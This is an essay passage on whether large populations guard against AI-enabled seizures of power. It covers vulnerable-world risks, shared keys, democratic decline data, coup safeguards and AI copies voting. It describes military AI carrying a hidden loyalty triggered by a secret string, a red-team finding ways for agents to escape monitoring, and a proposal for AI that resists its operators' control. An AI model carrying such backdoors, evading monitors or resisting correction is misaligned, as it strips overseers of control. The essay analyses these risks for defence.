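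Herd's argument also depends on the ruler living for a very long time. If rulers still died and ten ruled in succession, each with a 5 percent chance of being terrible, the chance of at least one terrible ruler would be 40 percent.

One reader replied that Herd had only shown powerful people to be evil in the ordinary way. Everyone gets chances to gain by hurting others, the reader argued, and good people differ from bad ones in whether they take them. The reader compared Herd's argument to the claim that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". Herd answered that he was describing a world where hurting people was no longer profitable, and that a ruler with more empathy than sadism would be enough for a good future on average.

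That answer addresses harm done for gain but does less to support his claim that rulers would improve. A person with nothing to fear also has little need to listen, and may be too comfortable to reconsider anything. Forethought worries about flattery for the same reason. Herd expects a superintelligence to flatter only on request, and thinks a ruler who asked it to soften its criticism would at least remember asking. But people in power often choose advisers who agree with them, and knowing this doesn't seem to trouble them.

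### How rulers treat people they do not need

Leopold II of Belgium ruled two countries at once. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with an elected parliament. In the Congo, which he controlled personally from 1885 to 1908, his agents forced people to collect rubber through hostage-taking, mutilation and killing, and a very large number died. He was the same man in both places, so his character cannot explain the difference. Racism and distance surely explain some of it, but so does the fact that the Congolese had no way to restrain him.

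Herd also mentions Leopold, whose cruelty he attributes to the rubber trade. A ruler whose machines produced everything would have no reason to force anyone to work, but a government can still harm people whose labour it doesn't need. The United States wanted Native Americans' land far more than their labour, and in the 1830s it drove tens of thousands of them out of the Southeast. A ruler with advanced AI might likewise want land and energy for data centres, at least until the resources of space were within reach. Herd accepts that the transition could be rough.

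The Gulf monarchies are more encouraging, because they have provided generously for citizens whose taxes they don't need. But their rulers still have reasons to fear a revolt, so this generosity may be partly meant to prevent one. No past ruler has been both free of any need for his subjects and safe from them, so we can't be sure from history how such a ruler would behave.

The essay *The benevolence of the butcher* (2023) argues, much as *Gradual Disempowerment* does, that ordinary people have prospered because the powerful needed them. It describes a scenario in which about 10,000 people own all the advanced AI and robots. They could trade with each other and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Neither strikes nor revolts would put any pressure on the owners.

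Ten thousand is also the lower end of Forethought's range. A group of that size might well include one or two very compassionate people who would look after everyone else, but people outside the group would have no way to make them do so.

A commenter on the *butcher* essay thought it underrated formal power, because states collect taxes by force rather than relying on the kindness of companies, and voters in a democracy still control the state. Owners of capital also depend on the law, since most of their wealth consists of legal titles that courts and police uphold. The commenter doubted that American democracy survives mainly because of labour's share of national income, but agreed that human soldiers and officials now provide unwritten checks, and that governments would need to turn these into formal rules before AI took over the work.

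The essay's author replied that institutions might last for a while through inertia, until the people in charge gradually noticed how much they could get away with. This fits the earlier evidence that democratic habits can delay a capture of power but are risky to rely on indefinitely. The two positions are compatible if governments act during the delay.

### Dangerous technology in many hands

Herd's second argument depends on a technology that lets a few people do catastrophic harm. Nick Bostrom gives the fullest account of this danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Scientists could not have known this was impossible until they had done the research. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed, even though almost everyone would have wanted to prevent it.

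His hypothesis is that some level of technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in major ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade. Three features of today's world make it vulnerable:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
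- Countries have no reliable way to solve their most serious shared problems.
- A large population has a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The last feature reverses the political argument for a large population, because the variety that produces rivals and objectors also produces people who want to cause mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so if it were easy. At one in a million, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 such people and a world of one billion would have 1,000. If each could destroy a city, both worlds would be devastated.

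So a smaller population would give little protection. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 to 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would kill a million people per use or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to thousands. If that number could lie anywhere across five powers of ten, each power equally likely, halving the number of attackers would prevent devastation in about 6 percent of cases. Halving the population would have roughly the same effect.

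Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" considers surveillance as a way to prevent catastrophic attacks. In one scenario, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when someone seems to be preparing an attack. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Strong global government might also be necessary, because a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone.

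These measures would make capture far more dangerous. Bostrom warns that if a small interest group or a harmful ideology took over a world government, political progress might end for good. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh this risk, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

An optimist can reply that defences improve along with weapons. If one person uses AI to design a virus, others can use it to design a vaccine, and governments and large companies will usually have more computing power than a lone attacker. Herd answers that defenders would have to succeed against every kind of weapon, while attackers need only one that works. He is right about weapons that act quickly and could kill billions. For other weapons, it may be worth accepting attacks that defenders can contain in order to prevent a few people from controlling AI.

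### Access and authority

"Power over AI" can mean access, which is the ability to make a system do something, or authority, which is a share in deciding what anyone may use it for. American voters have some authority over their country's nuclear weapons because they elect the president who controls them, but they have no access. A missile crew has access but no authority to decide on a launch.

When many people control a dangerous AI system, the risk depends on whether each of them can use it alone. Suppose 100 people control the system and each independently has a 1 percent chance of wanting to cause a catastrophe. If any of them can use it alone, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will be willing and able to cause a catastrophe. If they must decide by majority vote, the chance that at least 51 of them want one is practically zero.

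If everyone had to agree, one obstinate person could block even a harmless decision. *The benevolence of the butcher* suggests giving each citizen part of a cryptographic key, a code that the AI requires before it follows an order. The paper says that no individual should be able to paralyse the country but doesn't settle how to prevent this. One way would be to require only some of the parts, say 600 out of 1,000. Misusing the system would then take 600 people, and blocking an order would take 401.

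Most of the case against spreading power is about giving more people access to it, because Forethought's destroyers and the attackers that Bostrom and Herd fear can act alone. Majority votes or a system of shared keys would spread authority without giving any such person what they need. Authority is also what most of the case for spreading power is about, but the first Forethought model depends on powerholders owning resources that they can trade as well. A bodhisattva whom the majority always outvoted would achieve nothing, so majority rule would have to leave people with some resources of their own, perhaps a galaxy that they had no right to destroy.

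People can often benefit from a dangerous technology without having full access to it. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. AI companies can let the public use a system while blocking requests for help with weapons. But these arrangements give the companies, and whoever monitors them, power that nobody else has, so the arrangements are safer if many people have authority over the rules.

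Legal authority over AI may not be enough to control it. As the *butcher* essay points out, a citizen's shares in an AI fund are only pieces of paper if a handful of people control the machines. Voters could have the legal right to direct an AI system, and its operators could still ignore them. One protection is to have several operators. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers to make AI-enabled coups harder.

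Several countries could also share control. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argues that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that a whole coalition of democracies is unlikely to do so. If the countries wrote the AI's rules together, they would also be less likely to make it loyal to a single head of state. If each of five countries independently had a 20 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about 1 in 3,000. The real risk is higher, because a war or an economic crisis could affect them all at once, and because one country could seize all the data centres if they were on its territory.

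## What a large population can do when democracy holds and when it fails

A coalition of democracies can guard against a seizure of AI only while its members stay democratic. In a democracy, citizens who lose their jobs can still vote. How much voting restrains a government depends on how closely policy follows what voters want and on whether elections continue.

### Do majorities get their way?

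The best-known study of this question, by the American political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared survey answers on 1,779 national policy issues from 1981 to 2002 with what the government then did. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government’s Policies* reports their conclusion that the average American's preferences had a "near-zero" effect, while rich people and organised interest groups had a good deal of influence. They also found that the system resists change of any kind. When about 80 percent of the public wanted a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time.

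Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, objects that rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government is following. He argues that Gilens and Page's test greatly underestimates the influence of middle-income Americans. Gilens and Page disputed this in a published reply. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) looked at the same proposals and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time.

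The most recent criticism, Enns's *How a Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*, goes further and re-examines Gilens's earlier work. More than 8,250 academic publications have cited that work and the joint paper. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), a summary posted on a statistics blog, Enns attributes the central result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups vanishes when the groups are combined.

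Suppose, for example, that the government gives both income groups equal weight, so that a proposal's chance of adoption is the average of the two groups' levels of support.

| Middle-income support | Rich support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% |

Adoption rises with middle-income support among the proposals that the rich like more (the top two rows), and also among those they like less. This pattern isn't visible in the first column alone. There, people on middle incomes seem to have no influence, because proposals with 40, 50 and 60 percent support all have a 50 percent chance of adoption on average. The rich seem to have plenty, because the chance rises from 40 to 60 percent as their support grows.

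If Enns is right, the main evidence that ordinary voters have no influence is unsound, but that doesn't prove they have as much as the rich. In the example, support among the rich also rises within each pair of rows, so we can't tell from the pattern whose opinion the government is following. Voters probably have some influence, though less than they should have in democratic theory, and how much is still in dispute. However much they have, a larger population doesn't make majority opinion stronger, because 60 percent is the same majority in a country of five million as in one of 300 million.

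### What happened when most Americans thought AI was moving too fast

AI policy is a current test. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 people in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. The 64 percent represents roughly 170 million people and includes 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found a similar majority, 63 percent, in February.

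Federal policy did not follow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump resisted a slowdown, even though leaders of the AI companies were themselves calling for one, because he feared that China would gain an advantage. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule slows those companies but leaves American developers free to continue.

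The clearest slowdown after the poll came from a company. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Voters had no say in Anthropic's decision, and the company can reverse it.

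Two months is short compared with the four years Gilens allowed for a policy to change. "Too fast" is also a feeling, and people who share it may disagree about what to do. Many of them want other things too. About half of adults told AP-NORC that promoting innovation should be a high priority.

A bigger obstacle is that the majority has nobody obvious to vote for. In the same poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. A large majority spread across both parties can't change policy by switching between them unless the parties offer different policies.

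Voters can remove a government more easily than they can steer it, and removal matters more for preventing capture. Removal requires only an opposition willing to take over and an honest count of the votes.

### What size does without elections

Most people don't have that power. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg measures democracy around the world using ratings by thousands of scholars and country experts. Its latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), finds that 74 percent of the world's population, or six billion people, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50 percent in 2005. V-Dem classes four of the five most populous countries as autocracies: India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan. It no longer counts the fifth, the United States, as a liberal democracy because the president has escaped many of the usual checks, though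 elections there remain largely unaffected.

A large population does not by itself produce rivals to a country's rulers. China has 1.4 billion people, but the many ambitious ones can reach office only through the Communist Party. The party has about 100 million members, and seven men sit on its top committee. In 2018, only two of almost 3,000 delegates to the national legislature voted against abolishing the limit on presidential terms.

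Chinese leaders still worry about large numbers of people acting together. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported that censors left much harsh criticism online but deleted posts that might lead people to gather or act together. The government seems to worry more about a few thousand people who might meet than about many separate critics. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against the strict Covid rules, and within weeks the government dropped most of those rules. The virus was already escaping control and the economy was suffering, so the protests may only have hastened the decision, and they gave the protesters no share in power.

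Russia, with over 140 million people, holds multiparty elections, but in March 2024 the official result gave Vladimir Putin 87 percent of the vote after the authorities had jailed or barred his serious opponents. The war in Ukraine gave Russians leverage outside elections, because the government needed soldiers. When Putin called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, several hundred thousand people left the country. Over the next two years, the army relied mainly on volunteers, whom it attracted with large payments because the government could not safely force people to serve. But it needed only about one Russian in 500, so most people's unwillingness to fight made little difference. Autonomous weapons would reduce that need further.

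The most serious challenge to Putin in those years came from a few thousand armed men, and the rest of the population took almost no part in it. In June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow in a day, before its leader made a deal and turned back.

Recent trends give some reason to doubt that a large population protects democracy. The world's average level of liberal democracy, as measured by V-Dem, has fallen by 10 percent from its 2012 peak when every country counts equally. It has fallen by 30 percent from its 2003 peak when countries are weighted by population, so the decline has been worse in more populous countries. The 44 countries that are becoming less democratic have an average of 77 million people, while the 18 becoming more democratic have an average of about 23 million.

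A few very populous countries account for much of this. Our World in Data, using the same ratings, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people make up most of the difference. V-Dem classes India as an autocracy that holds elections. If its experts had rated India slightly above the dividing line, the share of the world's people living under autocracy would be below 60 percent.

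Kaufman (2025) is less alarmed and describes the number of outright democratic collapses as "far from catastrophic", though he adds that such counts miss many countries where democracy has weakened without collapsing. V-Dem itself counts 87 democracies, down from a peak of 95 in 2016 but up from 36 fifty years ago. These figures show that a large population has not been enough to prevent democracy from failing, but not that it causes the failure.

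### How often countries recover

A democracy that begins to decline usually breaks down, as the research cited by von Knebel found. In a 2025 policy brief, V-Dem counts 49 such declines since 1994 with a known outcome, of which 41 ended in autocracy. But democracy soon returned after 54 percent of the breakdowns in that period, according to the brief. Speed seems to matter a great deal, since successful reversals came on average within about five years of the start of the decline. No country, with the possible exception of Bolivia, has recovered its earlier level of democracy after more than ten years.

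Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, reply that these recoveries rarely last. They checked whether countries that had returned to democracy kept the level they had regained for at least five years. Before 1994, 82 percent did. Since then, only two of 19 have, Mali and Malawi, and both stopped being democratic in the sixth year. The test is strict, since a country can slip a little and still hold real elections. But combining the two sets of figures very roughly suggests that, out of 100 democracies that start to decline, 16 avoid a breakdown, another 45 recover from one, and about five of those recoveries last.

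One reason they give is that a defeated leader's appointees stay in office. In Poland, the Law and Justice party filled the constitutional court with loyalists after 2015, and the court has obstructed the government that replaced the party in 2023. New leaders may also like the powers they inherit. Zambia's president came to office in 2021 promising to restore democracy, but V-Dem now classes the country as an autocracy again, though only just.

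AI could make both problems worse. A new government that inherited an AI-run administration would have to find out whom the systems really served, and it would be strongly tempted to keep any that were loyal to whoever held office.

V-Dem's brief lists what has helped countries recover: independent courts, an honest election authority, a united opposition and large, sustained protests, ideally within the first four to six years. A larger population can supply more protesters, although protests sometimes provoke more repression. The other three depend on fairly few people in the right positions. If a ruler replaced officials and police with loyal AI during those first years, there might be no one left in those positions to start a recovery.

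### Safeguards that could replace lost leverage

If soldiers and officials can no longer refuse to help with a coup, another safeguard must replace their refusal. Forethought proposes ways to build one into AI systems, by making them refuse to help, and into the rules about who controls them.

The first is AI that puts the law above its operator, and so would refuse an illegal order to arrest the legislature. This works only if training makes the refusal reliable, nobody can retrain the system in secret, and the law itself remains sound.

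That last condition may be the hardest to meet, because elected leaders who dismantle democracy now tend to do it gradually and in ways that appear legal. In El Salvador, a congress controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party replaced the judges of the highest court. He won a second term in 2024 despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election, and in 2025 congress abolished term limits. An AI that accepted the new court's reading of the law would have had little reason to object. Law-following AI is therefore less useful against a president who can change the constitution than against a general who ignores it.

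Another safeguard is to require several parties to approve the most dangerous uses. For example, an army's AI could be allowed to act inside the country only if the defence ministry, a legislative committee and a court all agreed. Forethought also recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The approvers have to be independent of each other, and a ruling party can quickly end that independence by choosing the judges, as happened in Poland. The rules also need an exception for emergencies such as a missile attack, when there is no time to get every approval, and a plotter would try to use that exception.

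Audits are meant to catch hidden loyalties, but testing a model's behaviour is not enough to find them. Suppose a military AI serves the public until it reads a secret string of 12 letters, and then obeys someone else. There are about 95 million billion possible strings, so testers who tried a million every second would need 3,000 years to try them all. Auditors therefore have to examine the training data, the code and the inner workings of the model, and the developer has to give them access. They also need the freedom to publish what they find.

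By late 2026, outsiders had some of this access at two leading companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access much like employees'. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

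METR had already used such access to test how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reports that two researchers found, over three weeks, several ways for an agent to escape notice. They also found that one major type of training had no monitoring when they began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. A search for hidden loyalties, which this test did not attempt, would need the same kind of access.

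These arrangements are still weak protection against a company's own leaders, who agreed to them and helped set their terms. A short delay in publication does little harm when the finding is a software flaw, but it could matter a great deal if the finding were that the chief executive had a private army of AI agents. METR also works with both companies, so the two sets of assessors are not fully independent. A military that modified a model after buying it would need a separate audit.

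Buying from several suppliers would keep one compromised model from controlling everything. The models would have to be separate, because two companies that build on the same model could inherit the same hidden loyalty. The other systems would also have to resist a coup, not just refuse to join it. If three suppliers each provided a third of a country's robots, a coup using one supplier's robots could succeed unless the other two-thirds had orders to stop it.

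Shared access would give legislators, courts and watchdogs AI about as good as the executive's, so they could spot a plot or check a complicated new law. This works only if the best systems are not far ahead of what everyone else can get. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public ones. The real gap is larger, because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. Widening access, unlike widening authority, also puts dangerous abilities within reach of more people.

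Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. But it argues that removing some of them would require other people's consent, and that leaders may never think of seizing power unless they see an easy opportunity. It also argues that even the powerful should want strong safeguards as long as they don't know which of them would win. That argument gets weaker as one company or government pulls ahead, which is a reason to act early.

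Population size helps a little here. A country of 300 million can more easily support several AI developers and auditors than a country of one million, which would have to buy from abroad. But wealth and computing power matter more than population. Voters would help mainly by demanding the safeguards while their votes still count. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten American adults said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar proportions in both parties.

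### AI that no group controls

All of these safeguards leave people in charge of the AI, and the philosopher Simon Friederich thinks this is the underlying problem. An AI that reliably does what its operators want gives them enormous power, and he expects someone to abuse it eventually, even if the first operators are kind. If the chance of catastrophic abuse were 1 percent each year, the risk would be about 40 percent over 50 years and 87 percent over 200. By contrast, the danger that an AI accidentally pursues the wrong goals is greatest during its development, and would mostly disappear if researchers learned how to prevent it.

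He does not think regulation would be enough. A law might reserve the most powerful AI for elected leaders and limit what they could do with it, but if a leader broke the law, an obedient AI would help. He therefore suggests that democracies build AI that serves human welfare and respects people's rights but does not take its goals from any person or group. It would resist anyone who tried to take it over and make sure later systems did the same. He compares it to a university system with academic freedom, or to a constitutional court that outlasts every government.

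An AI that resists takeover by a dictator would also be outside the public's control. It would have to tell the dictator apart from an elected government trying to correct a mistake, and if it judged wrongly, there might be no way to overrule it. Friederich accepts that it would probably develop preferences of its own, perhaps about how people organise their cities or markets, and that people would have to accommodate some of them. Under Pettit's account of freedom, citizens would then depend on the AI's goodwill as they might on a kind ruler's, and a population of a billion would be no safer than one of a million.

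His plan also calls for democracies to develop such AI before their rivals, although he recognises that a race makes accidents more likely. He has since said that development may have to slow radically for the transition to go well. He takes seriously a risk that the other safeguards only reduce. But people would then have to build a trustworthy ruler instead of choosing one, and nobody yet knows how to check that such a system would stay trustworthy for centuries.

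### Buying a majority with copies

AI could also change what it means to have a large population. Some future AI systems might be digital minds, with experiences and interests of their own. If so, there would be a case for giving them votes, for the same reasons people have them. But a company could copy a digital mind as easily as it copies software. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue that principles such as "one person, one vote" and the freedom to reproduce would need to change once someone could mass-produce minds with political influence.

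Suppose that N people vote and a party has the support of a share s of them, where s is less than half. If every copy votes for that party, the number it needs to draw level is

copies = N × (1 − 2s)

If copies of an AI could vote, a party with 40 percent support among 150 million voters would need just over 30 million copies to gain a majority. At a hypothetical $100 each, they would cost about $3 billion, or about a fifth of what candidates and other groups spent on the 2024 US federal elections. Parents can't add votes this way by having children, because children take 18 years to reach voting age and often disagree with their parents.

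In this case a large human population does give some protection, because the cost of gaining a majority rises in proportion to the number of voters. With 1.5 million voters instead of 150 million, the party would need only 300,000 copies, at a cost of $30 million. But if the cost of a copy halved every two years, an electorate a hundred times as large would be protected for only about 13 years longer. The copies would also add none of the variety that is supposed to make large numbers valuable, since they would be no more independent of each other than robots running the same software.

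One remedy is for all copies of a mind to share a single vote. This removes the electoral gain from copying, but it becomes unfair if the copies live separate lives and grow as different as human twins. It would also need a rule for how different two minds must be to count separately, and a buyer could evade that rule by making small changes to each copy. Making copies wait 18 years to vote, as children do, would force the buyer to pay for their upkeep for much longer, though a rich and patient buyer might still do so.

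Governments could instead use licences to limit how many voting minds anyone may create. Whoever issued the licences would choose part of the electorate, so a ruling party could approve minds that were likely to support it. Reserving a fixed share of seats for humans would avoid this problem and guarantee them some power. But if digital minds have interests as important as ours, this would give them less than an equal say, however many of them there were.
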